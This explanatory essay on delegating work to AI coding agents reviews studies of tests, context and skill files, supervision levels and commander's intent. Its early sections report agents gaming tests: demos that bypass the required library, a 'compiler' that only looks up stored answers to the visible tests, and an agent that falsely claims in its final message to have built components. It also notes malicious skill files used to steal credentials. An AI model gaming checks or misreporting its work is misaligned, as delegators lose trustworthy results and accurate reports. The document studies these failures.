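A software test is a success criterion that an agent can check repeatedly without asking anyone. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined what happens to the rest of the job when an agent has such a test.

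The Microsoft researchers asked agents to rebuild a data table for web pages that lets people sort columns and select rows. The original was written in React, a programming framework, and the agents had to reproduce it in another framework, Angular. The instructions called for a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers could put into their own applications. The agents had access to the complete original, so they could always check how the table should behave.

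The researchers measured behavior with 222 tests, which open the table in a browser and check, for instance, whether clicking a column heading sorts the rows. Because a library does nothing until an application uses it, the tests run on a demo, a small sample application that displays the table. The demo should get all of the table's behavior from the library, but a demo that contains its own copy of the behavior will pass the same tests.

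Two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, attempted the task in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. Each agent ran three times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 18 runs.

- **No test access:** the agent had to verify its own work, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards.
- **Access with a warning:** the agent could run the tests as often as it liked and see the name of each test and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal."
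- **Access without the warning:** the agent had the same access, but the instructions left out the warning and some other guidance.

After each run, the researchers also checked whether four features came from the library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. The table lists the three runs in order.

| Agent | Test access | Tests passed (of 222) | Features that bypassed the library (of 4) |
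|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries. They mostly checked their work with small tests of their own, which did not try the table in a browser. In one Claude run, the agent considered a browser test but decided against it. With access, the agents passed nearly all the tests, except in one GPT run where the agent looked up how to use them, never ran them, and scored 161.

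In seven of the eleven runs that used the tests, at least one feature bypassed the library. Across those runs, 12 features had a version in the library that the demo ignored, and 8 had no working version in the library. The researchers confirmed that the 12 versions were unused by replacing the library's code with code that does nothing. After this change, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed in one GPT run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run whose demo used the library.

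Nothing in the agents' final messages indicated this. In one run, a GPT agent put the whole table into a single file and produced no library, but reported that it had implemented the Angular components, including sorting, selection and resizing. A manager who read that message and looked at the score would have had good reason to accept the work.

### The two agents and the warning

At least one feature bypassed the library in five of the six GPT runs with test access, compared with two of the six Claude runs. In total, 16 of the 24 features in the GPT runs bypassed it, compared with 4 of 24 in the Claude runs. Ma and colleagues compare the two as products, each with its own default settings, so the difference may not come from the models alone.

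The warning may have helped Claude, which kept all four features in the library in all three runs with the warning but in only one of three without it. It did much less for GPT, where three features still bypassed the library in both of the warned runs that used the tests. Across both agents, at least one feature bypassed the library in two of six runs with the warning and five of six without it. If the warning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 24% of the time. The same figure applies to the difference between the agents, since features bypassed the library in two of Claude's six runs and five of GPT's six.

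The instructions with and without the warning also had different stopping rules. With the warning, the agent was to stop when it believed its work was complete and correct. Without it, the agent was to stop when the tests passed and it had "covered what the task requires." The second rule makes passing the tests part of what counts as finished, which could matter as much as the missing warning.

Ma and colleagues conclude that no agent used the tests merely as an aid. This seems harsh for the three Claude runs with the warning, which passed every test and kept the library in use. But those runs left out some of the less visible work. Each of the three Claude runs without test access included the file that lets other programmers install the library and 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests. The six Claude runs with test access included neither.

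### Why the agents neglected the library

The task description was identical in all 18 runs and asked for reusable building blocks, not "monolithic demos." This requirement lacked only a test. Because the agents had the instruction and did not follow it, this is not a specification failure by the definition used so far.

Ma and colleagues prefer not to call it reward hacking either, since the tests were accurate and a correct library would pass them all. But it fits the broader definition given earlier, because the tests were a proxy for a working library and several runs passed them without producing one.

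The multitask model explains some of these results better than others. It fits the missing installation files and the features that never made it into the library, since in both cases the agent skipped work that wasn't measured. It fits the 12 unused features poorly, because the agent wrote each behavior twice, once in the library and once in the demo, which took more work than connecting the two. None of the runs hit a limit on time or text, so the agents did not have to ration effort between tasks.

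Staw and Boettger's proofreaders may be a closer comparison. The agents may have inferred from the tests what counted, much as a student given the goal of correcting grammar infers that content isn't part of the task. In one run, a GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe." Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may learn this in training, where developers often reward them for passing tests, but their experiment can't show whether they do.

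The runs without test access are a weaker comparison than the zeros in the table suggest. Those agents built no demo, so they had nowhere to put a second copy of the behavior. The researchers tested each library by writing small applications that used it. The four Claude runs that used the tests and kept the library intact are better evidence that the agents could have avoided the problem.

### SpecBench

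*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar problem on a larger scale. It has 30 tasks, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time, but it never sees the held-out tests, which check whether the features work together.

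For a database, one visible test might group employees by salary band, and another might join the employee table to the department table. A held-out test might compute the average salary in each department, which means the program must join and group in one request. The specification requires features to work in combination, and the researchers' own version of each program passes both sets of tests.

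The researchers define the gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the researchers' line count. No task under 10,000 lines produced a gap above 21 points, but among tasks over 25,000 lines the gap reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. Size predicted the gap only loosely, though (*R*² = 0.21), and some small tasks also produced sizable gaps.

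Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test results. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. Even the strongest had a gap. The models date from around the start of 2026, so newer ones may do better on the same tasks.

A delegator who switches to a cheaper model and relies on the visible tests to catch any loss of quality could miss it, because the test report would look almost the same.

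### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking. But an agent that tried to build the whole database and failed would produce the same gap as one that ignored everything outside the visible tests. They describe four programs whose gaps had very different causes.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
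| Codex's lookup-table "compiler" | 97% | 0% | 97 | It stored the answers to the visible tests |
| An earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | It was genuine but incomplete |
| A database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Its features did not share information |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | It accepted invalid programs |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The first one in the table did not do this. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, and written a program that retrieved the right result for each test. This is clearly gaming, although the harness contributed to it. The harness generated several candidates and kept the one with the highest score on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler that the agent had written earlier.

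Such cases were rare. When the researchers classified the agents' programs, they found far more whose features worked separately but not together, or that failed in unusual cases. They say the database was not a deliberate hack.

Claude's C Compiler differs because its developer never used SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using another collection of over 900 test programs. All of those programs were valid, so nobody had tested whether the compiler would reject invalid ones, as it should, and it often didn't. The held-out score may also overstate this compiler's quality, since about half of the held-out tests came from the collection its developer had used.

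The gap alone is therefore a poor measure of quality, since a program that fails every test has no gap. The incomplete compiler had a smaller gap than Claude's C Compiler but passed only about half as many of the held-out tests.

One way to separate gaming from inability is to show the agent tests that combine features and see whether it can pass them. Zhao and colleagues tried this with mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine the features once the tests required it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, probably because the agents found the combinations hard to build. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points.

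The decline with capability fits both explanations. Stronger models may be better at combining features, or at recognizing that the visible tests are only a sample of what the delegator wants. On this evidence, most of the gap seems to come from both inability and too much attention to the visible tests, with occasional outright cheating.

Asking the agent to look for its own shortcuts does not reliably reduce them. In earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. About 79% of the time, the agent improved its visible score without improving performance in realistic use. This rate fell to 59% when the agent had to review its work for shortcuts after every improvement in the score. But on a different set of programming problems, the same kind of review raised the rate from 44% to 65%.

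### What criteria add for agents

Access to the tests helped the agents a great deal in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Agents without it passed an average of 170 of the 222 tests. Four of the six Claude runs with access passed all 222 with all four features still in the library. A delegator who discovered these shortcuts and then withheld the tests would usually get a library with several dozen faults.

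It is less clear that the tests prevented specification failures. The agents had the full original to copy in every run, so they could have found every requirement in the tests there. The tests showed the agents which behaviors were still wrong. This resembles the cycle of work, feedback and revision in the successful rubric studies. An agent can repeat that cycle many times in an afternoon, and one agent ran the tests 114 times.

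Onagh and Nayebi's experiment comes closer to testing criteria as part of a specification, because both of their templates had a field for acceptance criteria. The short template barely helped and the long one helped a lot, but each also included other fields, so the effect of the criteria can't be separated out. The result does suggest that a field for acceptance criteria helps little if the delegator writes only the obvious ones.

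None of these experiments compared agents' performance on the same task with and without a written criterion while keeping everything else the same. Adding a sentence such as "the total must match the accounts department's figure" plausibly helps, especially when the agent can check whether it has met the criterion, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Held-out checks

A delegator can withhold some checks from the agent, as SpecBench does. The sales manager could tell the agent that the total must match the accounts department's figure, then check the North region's total after the agent finishes. An agent that copied the overall figure and guessed the regional ones would pass the first check and probably fail the second.

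A held-out check catches a worker who has memorized answers or worked only on what the visible checks cover. The lookup-table compiler scored 97% on the visible tests and zero on the held-out ones. But a held-out check detects the failure after the work is done, so the delegator still has to send the report back or fix it.

The check also loses some of its value with use. If the manager tells the agent that the North region's total is wrong, the agent can correct that region and leave the others alone. After a few rounds, the held-out checks are no longer hidden from the agent, and the manager needs new ones. An agent whose memory or notes carry over to next month may also have a record of the old checks.

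Held-out checks can also be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined programming tasks for training models. Some tested functions unrelated to the request, and others required the program's output to reproduce a typing error. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail these tests. If a check depends on a requirement that the specification doesn't imply, the specification should state that requirement, even if the delegator keeps the check itself private.

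### Checking the deliverable itself

More tests of the same kind would not have solved the problem in Ma and colleagues' experiment, because all 222 tests examined the demo and the delegator wanted the library. A better check would be whether the demo depends on the library. The researchers tested this by disabling the library and seeing whether the tests began to fail.

Similarly, if the agent submits a spreadsheet, the sales manager can add a $100 order to a copy of the sales file and recalculate. The total should rise by $100. If it stays the same, the agent probably typed in the accounts department's figure instead of calculating it.

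The manager could also state this as a criterion at the start, by writing "the total must update when the sales file changes." Ma and colleagues did not try giving agents such a criterion. It would probably have prevented the most obvious shortcut, since the agents were good at passing the checks they had. But it would have covered only one more requirement, and judging by the missing installation files, the agents would probably still have missed others.

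Some qualities can be checked only by using the product. To train models that build web pages, the Qwen Team used an AI judge that opens each page in a browser, clicks through it and scores it against a rubric. They report that this judge was harder to fool than one that only read the code, because models could influence the code-reading judge by writing more code. They also argue that any check only approximates what a person wants, partly because people often discover an expectation only when a result violates it.

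Checks on the finished product also miss violations of rules about how the work should be done, as in the AM-Bench runs where the agent completed the task without complying. The manager still has to look at the agent's log to find those violations.

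## Scaffolding and written procedures

Scaffolding is temporary support that a teacher withdraws as the learner improves. It helps a worker who gets stuck partway through a task, whereas a success criterion only describes the finished work.

### What a tutor does

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, used the word "scaffolding" to describe how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The tutor took care of whatever was beyond the child, and the child did the rest. *Scaffolding Principles*, a summary of the idea, lists six jobs for the tutor:

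- getting the child interested in the task
- simplifying the task by reducing the number of steps
- keeping the child working toward the goal
- pointing out differences between the child's attempt and the ideal solution
- limiting frustration and risk
- demonstrating an ideal version of the task

Some of these jobs concern feelings and motivation, which matter less for an AI agent. Instructions written in advance can simplify a task and include a demonstration, but someone has to check in during the work to point out what is wrong with a particular attempt.

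The 1976 paper on scaffolding is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick notes that the paper was descriptive, and that educators soon merged it with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory of learning and seldom questioned its foundations.

### Whether withdrawing support helps students

Experiments came later, many of them on software that gives students hints and other guidance. *Synthesizing results from empirical research on computer-based scaffolding*, a meta-analysis of 144 experiments, found an average effect of *g* = 0.46 on cognitive outcomes for students working on open-ended problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is about the same as the average effects of worked examples and rubrics.

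Scaffolding originally meant temporary support, so one might expect withdrawing it to matter. Two smaller analyses by the same research group suggested that it did. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) found that support worked better when it stayed in place than when the software withdrew it on a fixed schedule. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues), which covered 35 studies, found that adjusting support to the student's performance also worked better than a fixed schedule.

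The analysis of 144 experiments found no detectable difference between support that changed over time and support that stayed the same, or between different reasons for changing it. The earlier results may have been due to chance in a small sample. Either way, a manager has little reason to take a checklist away from a junior colleague on a fixed date.

### Levels of supervision in medical training

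Hospitals can't let trainees learn by making mistakes on patients, so they have thought harder than most employers about when to reduce supervision. In 2005 the medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced the "entrustable professional activity", which *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities* defines as a unit of professional practice that a supervisor can fully entrust to a trainee. According to ten Cate, the key question is whether supervisors can trust a particular trainee with a particular activity, and the answer is one of five levels of supervision.

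| Level | The trainee | For the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes | Watches the manager prepare the report |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor present | Prepares it while the manager watches |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor available | Prepares it alone; the manager checks it before it goes out |
| 4 | Acts without supervision | Prepares and sends it |
| 5 | Supervises someone more junior | Checks a newer colleague's report |

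A person has a separate level for each activity. A junior at level 4 for the sales report may still be at level 2 for a forecast, and can drop back a level after a bad mistake. Ten Cate recommends no more than 20 to 30 activities for a whole graduate medical program, so each activity is fairly broad.

The decision depends on more than the trainee's competence. *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training*, a theoretical article, lists factors in five categories: the trainee, the supervisor, the situation, the task, and the relationship between trainee and supervisor. A manager might reasonably let a junior send an internal report unchecked but review the same report before it goes to investors.

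### Context files and skill files

Engineers call an agent's harness a "scaffold", but it is permanent because even the most capable model needs one. The closest counterpart to a teacher's scaffolding is written guidance that the delegator could later remove. Agents get this guidance mainly in two forms.

The harness normally loads a context file, such as AGENTS.md, in every session. A skill file describes how to do one kind of task. The harness shows the agent only the skill file's name and a short description, and the agent loads the rest if it seems relevant. Skill files often come in a folder with templates, examples or small programs that the agent can run.

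For the sales report, a context file might name the accounts department's file as the official source and forbid sending customer records outside the company. A skill file might contain the ten-step guide to preparing the report.

### Context files on coding tasks

Companies that make coding agents recommend context files, and more than 60,000 public software projects have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. They collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a context file. Four agents attempted each task without the file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. An attempt succeeded if the code passed every test.

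| Agent | No context file | Agent's own file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average change in cost | – | +23% | +19% |

Neither the developers' files nor the agents' own files made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, although the developers' files did significantly better than the agents'. On 300 tasks from an older benchmark, the agents' files lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point and raised costs by 20%.

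The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which probably explains the extra cost. Three of the four models included a project overview in nearly all the files they generated, but agents with an overview didn't find the relevant code any sooner.

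These results are less informative about specification failures because the 138 requests were unusually complete. Many of the developers' original descriptions were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them to include the expected behavior and, for new features, a precise specification. That left little for a context file to add. The scoring also checked only whether the code worked, so an agent could pass even if it ignored the project's style rules.

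Rewriting the requests seems to have helped much more than the context files. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the requests in the older benchmark in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The rewriting model had access to the correct solution, so some of the gain could come from hints, even though it was instructed not to give the solution away.

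### A smaller test with newer agents

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions on tasks from three Python projects: no context file, the full file in the prompt, and a set of pages that the agent could look up on demand. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of attempts without a file and 56% in each of the other two conditions. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 59% without a file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the pages.

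With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri estimated by simulation that it would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. The results agree with those of Gloaguen and colleagues but add little to them.

Khatri's examination of the near misses, in which the code failed only one to four of the hidden tests, is more useful. The cause was usually a design mistake that no general guide to the project would have prevented. In one task, the tests required a program to renew its login credentials in advance, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri reran two near misses with both agents, and adding the context file never increased the number of passes.

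Khatri attributes these failures to a lack of skill, but some could be specification failures. The agents received the developers' own description of each change. If a description didn't say when to renew the credentials, the agent had to guess what the tests would require. Khatri could have settled the question by completing the descriptions and rerunning the tasks, but did not try this.

One file did save time by warning that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, that fell to 2.4 times, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, Khatri noticed it after the fact, and Codex showed no such change. But it makes sense that the warning would help, since an agent otherwise has to wait for the tests to learn how slow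 they are.

### SkillsBench

Skill files have produced much larger gains. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skill files from human contributors. Each combination attempted each task three times in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. Skill files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Gains for individual combinations ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

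| Field | Gain (points) | Without skill files | With skill files | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
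| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

In one science task, agents had to use the US Geological Survey's records of river flow to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, they improvised a statistical method and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill file that named the Survey's standard method and explained how to apply it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

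It is hard to say whether the agents lacked a skill or part of the specification. A hydrologist would know which method to use without being told, just as everyone in the sales office knows the privacy rule. To an outsider, both are requirements missing from the request.

Skill files had no consistent effect on cost. The cost per attempt fell for six of the ten combinations with price data and rose for the other four. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7's cost per attempt rose from $5.21 to $6.74, but the model also succeeded more often, so its cost per success fell from about $12 to $11.

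The 16.6-point gain is more than a delegator should expect from a typical skill file. Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that skill files made significantly easier, and used only high-quality files, which averaged 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available ones. Public files can also be dangerous. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skill files on a major marketplace to steal login credentials and cryptocurrency.

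### Skill files that agents write

Delegators could ask the agent to write a skill file instead of writing one themselves, but this has worked badly so far. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of SkillsBench in which agent-written files lowered success by 1.3 points. In the latest version, Li and colleagues found that such files lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points on the three combinations tested.

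Part of the drop comes from the experiment's design. One agent session wrote the file without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second session never opened the file. In one Claude Code run, writing the file used up the attempt before the agent produced a result.

Li and colleagues also blame confident mistakes in the files, but their main example is doubtful. In a file it wrote for itself, an agent assumed that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimeters, which made its answers wrong by a factor of 1,000. The researchers later changed the scoring to accept that assumption as well.

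These files are also unlikely to help much, because an agent that writes a procedure before trying the task can use only what it already knows or can look up, and it would have the same information while doing the task.

Practice might give an agent new information to put in its written procedures. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) used two optimization programs, GEPA and SkillOpt, to improve skill files for three software projects. Each program ran an agent on past tasks from a project, examined what went wrong, and revised the file. The agent solved 43 of 69 new tasks with an almost empty file, 51 with GEPA's files, and 44 with SkillOpt's. Neither gain was distinguishable from chance, and the agent runs cost about $2,014.

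One project's maintainer had a higher opinion of the files than their scores would suggest. One file included the fact that adding a new module means changing three other files, which nobody had written down before. The maintainer found much of that file too general to be useful, but would have accepted the GEPA file as a draft. On two unsolved problems from the project, the agent took 15 and 20 minutes without a skill file and 6 to 8 minutes with either of the optimized ones. The runs with optimized files also cost less and produced solutions of similar quality. Those were single attempts, so the time savings are only suggestive.

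Guidance can go out of date. In an early version of the experiment, Kozyrev and colleagues used tasks from different points in each project's history, and the resulting files described folders and functions that no longer existed. The agent followed the descriptions and failed. A sales guide that still names last year's file could cause the same problem.

### The effect of adding one rule

Comparisons with and without a whole file can't show which part of the file helps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, looked at individual rules. They found cases where a maintainer had added a rule naming a command, file or other identifier. For each, they had a model write a request that required the rule but didn't mention it, then compared answers given with the old and new versions of the skill file.

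Across 16 models and 300 requests, the new version raised compliance with the rule by an average of 41 percentage points. The gain was 51 to 66 points, depending on the model, when the old skill file didn't contain the command or file name. When it did, the gain was 8 points, partly because compliance in those cases started at 61%.

The automatic check looked for specific words in the answer, so a model could sometimes pass by repeating a name. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a version of the file that mentioned the name without stating the rule. Stating the rule as well raised compliance by a further 15 points. Adding unrelated text of the same length as the revision had no detectable effect.

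The gains were smaller when agents had to do the work instead of describing it. On 80 tasks, four agents took the required action 16 to 36 points more often with the new version. People judged the finished work of three agents without knowing which version had produced it, and correctness rose by only about 10 points on average. Following one rule is often only a small part of getting a task right. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill file, they kept only about half of the gain in taking the required action.

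### Why skill files did better than context files

The best explanation is that the successful skill files contained information the agents lacked. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed all other documentation from the projects, the agents' own context files raised success by 2.7% on average. With the documentation in place, such files mostly repeated it and did not help. The rule experiments by Wang, Zhao and colleagues also support this explanation, as do the smaller gains on SkillsBench in software and mathematics, which models' training already covers well.

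How well a file fits the task probably matters too. A context file covers a whole project, so most of it is irrelevant to any one request. SkillsBench supplied skill files that suited each task and left out tasks where the files made no difference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe another benchmark of 49 software tasks, on which skill files changed how agents worked but hardly changed their success rate. SkillsBench's selection of files and tasks may therefore explain much of the contrast between context files and skill files.

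A skill file also helps only if the agent opens it. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill file in 54% of its SkillsBench runs and succeeded in 69% of those. In the remaining runs it succeeded about 34% of the time, the same as when it had no skill files. Some of the gap may be due to task difficulty, because the agent may have skipped the files on harder tasks. Still, a vague description of a skill file could easily lead an agent to leave a good procedure unread.

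The evidence that longer files help less is mixed. Li and colleagues found gains of 19 to 21.5 points for tasks with shorter skill files and only 0.7 points for those with the longest, but the longest group contained five tasks, which may have differed in other ways. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a context file and success. In the rule experiments, length clearly reduced the benefit of a new rule mainly when the skill file filled about three quarters of the text the model could use. The benefit then fell from 42 to 27 points.

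Finally, guidance may interfere with something the model already does well. On SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with skill files. Li and colleagues examined some of these runs and found agents that followed an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have been enough, dropped a better approach of their own, or used a tool they couldn't get to work.

This resembles expertise reversal, but the evidence is weak. Each task had 54 runs in each condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is a difference of only four runs. Some of the 13 declines are probably due to chance. Still, Li and colleagues recommend stating when a procedure applies and what to do if it fails, which takes little effort. The sales guide could say, "If there is only one sales file, skip steps 2 to 4."

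### Withdrawing guidance from an agent

A teacher withdraws support as the learner improves, but practice doesn't change an agent's weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested skill files from which a maintainer had deleted a rule, and compliance with that rule fell by 27 to 33 points on each of eight models. A person who had followed the rule for a year would probably have kept following it out of habit.

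A delegator who switches to a newer model may be able to give less help with method, but still has to specify which sales file the office uses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same families and found that an added rule helped both about equally. Any difference is probably smaller than 8 points.

SkillsBench also shows no clear decline in the benefit of skill files as agents improve. Claude Opus 4.8 gained less from them than Opus 4.7 in the same harness (8.4 points versus 11.1), but MiniMax M3 gained more than the older M2.7 (23.3 versus 16.8). Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, the correlation between success without skill files and the gain from them is close to zero.

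Maintainers add more guidance than they remove. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that 60% of revised skill files grew longer and 24% became shorter. Only 0.4% of the change descriptions named a model version. A delegator who switches models could run a few old tasks with and without each part of the guide and delete the parts that no longer help. For example, they might delete the explanation of how to add up regional totals, but they should keep the name of the official sales file and the privacy rule.

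A record of reliable work is a better reason to reduce supervision than to remove guidance. An agent that has prepared twelve correct reports with a skill file has shown that it can do the job with the file. The manager might stop checking every total, which would move the agent from level 3 to level 4, but deleting the file would put the agent in an untested situation.

Levels of supervision would need some changes to suit agents. An agent's track record applies only to a particular combination of model, harness and instructions, so a new model, like a new trainee, would have to build its own. Each record should also cover only one kind of task, because METR's results varied so much between tasks of similar length.

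However, an agent can build a track record much faster than a trainee. The manager could hide the approved reports for the past twelve months from the agent, have it prepare its own versions in an afternoon, and compare the two sets. None of these studies tested whether supervising agents by levels prevents failures.

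## Purpose, context and unstated limits

A skill file contains only what somebody thought to write down. The sales manager would probably include the steps for preparing the report but leave out why the company wants it, because everyone in the office knows. A competent colleague knows without being told what the report is for, which file people normally use, and what nobody in the office would ever do with customer records.

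### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for what two people both know and know that they share. This shared knowledge lets them leave things out. If the manager and the junior have each noticed the two sales files, but neither realizes that the other has, the manager can't safely write "use the right one."

Some common ground comes from belonging to the same community, and some from shared experience. Two accountants can take it for granted that a monthly report covers a calendar month. A manager and a junior who sorted out the files together in October can refer to "the one we used last time."

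An AI agent has plenty of the first kind, because its training text covers accounting, law and office life. It has very little of the second beyond any notes the harness loads.

### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system to writing a contract. The paper is about reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behavior during training. A reward function leaves out much of what people value, just as an employment contract leaves out most of the job.

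Incomplete contracts between people can still work because laws, customs and social norms supply the missing terms. A junior employee's contract may not mention uploading the customer list to a chart-making website, but the employee knows that the employer and the customers would object. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can use laws, customs and norms to fill gaps in a contract, as people do.

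The argument applies to prompts as well as reward functions. But current language models are trained on a lot of text about laws and norms, so missing information is probably only part of the problem. An agent also has to recognize that a norm applies to the step it is about to take, and prioritize the norm over finishing the job.

### Orders that give a purpose

Orders may no longer fit the situation at a time when nobody can reach the commander, so many armies train officers to include the "commander's intent" in their orders. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* describes this as "the simplest possible story of what must be done and why." In its example, the order is to take a hill in order to cover a unit below. If the unit can't be seen from the hill, a subordinate who knows the reason for the order can look for a better position.

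The same article warns against giving two priorities, such as taking the hill and not losing any soldiers, without ranking them. A sales manager who wants the report today and every figure checked should likewise decide which matters more if there isn't time for both.

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues examined 35 statements of intent from US Army field exercises. From these, Klein proposed seven components, which Stewart lists in *Mission Command* (2009). The right column applies them to the sales report.

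| Component | For the sales report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The directors will use it to decide where to hire |
| Desired outcome | One page, with a total for each region |
| Sequence of the plan | Totals first, then commentary |
| Rationale for the plan | The commentary depends on the totals |
| Key decisions | Whether to wait if one region's figures are late |
| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | Directors mistake provisional figures for final ones |
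| Constraints and considerations | Customer records stay inside the company |

Only 8 of the 35 statements explained the higher-level purpose, though Klein suspected this was partly because no higher headquarters took part in the exercises. The officers included anti-goals least often. An Australian researcher asked 76 military personnel to rate the components, and they also rated anti-goals lowest. Even people trained to state their intent may leave out what they don't want.

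A written intent also depends on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Stewart cites the Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who compare intent to an iceberg. The written part is the tip, and personal, military and cultural expectations make up the rest. Stewart adds that armies need considerable time and money to train people to work this way.

### How often subordinates matched their commander

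Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well commanders convey their intent to subordinates. In each of four US Army battalions, the commander wrote orders, including a statement of intent, for four company commanders. The researchers then devised two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company's assigned mission, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next.

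The battalion commander described the response they expected from each company. The company commanders reasoned aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched the expected one.

This produced 32 decisions (4 battalions × 4 companies × 2 surprises). The battalion commanders accepted 17 as matches, but the researchers discounted six. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and chosen the expected action by luck. In the other three, the action was substantially different, but the battalion commander felt the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines." That left 11 matches, or 34%.

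Stewart objects that the study measured whether subordinates chose the action their commander had in mind, even though a statement of intent is meant to allow more than one acceptable action. Counting the three decisions that were "along the right lines" as matches raises the figure to 44%, and some of the 15 rejected decisions might also have served the commander's purpose. The study also had no group that worked without a statement of intent, so it can't show whether the statements helped.

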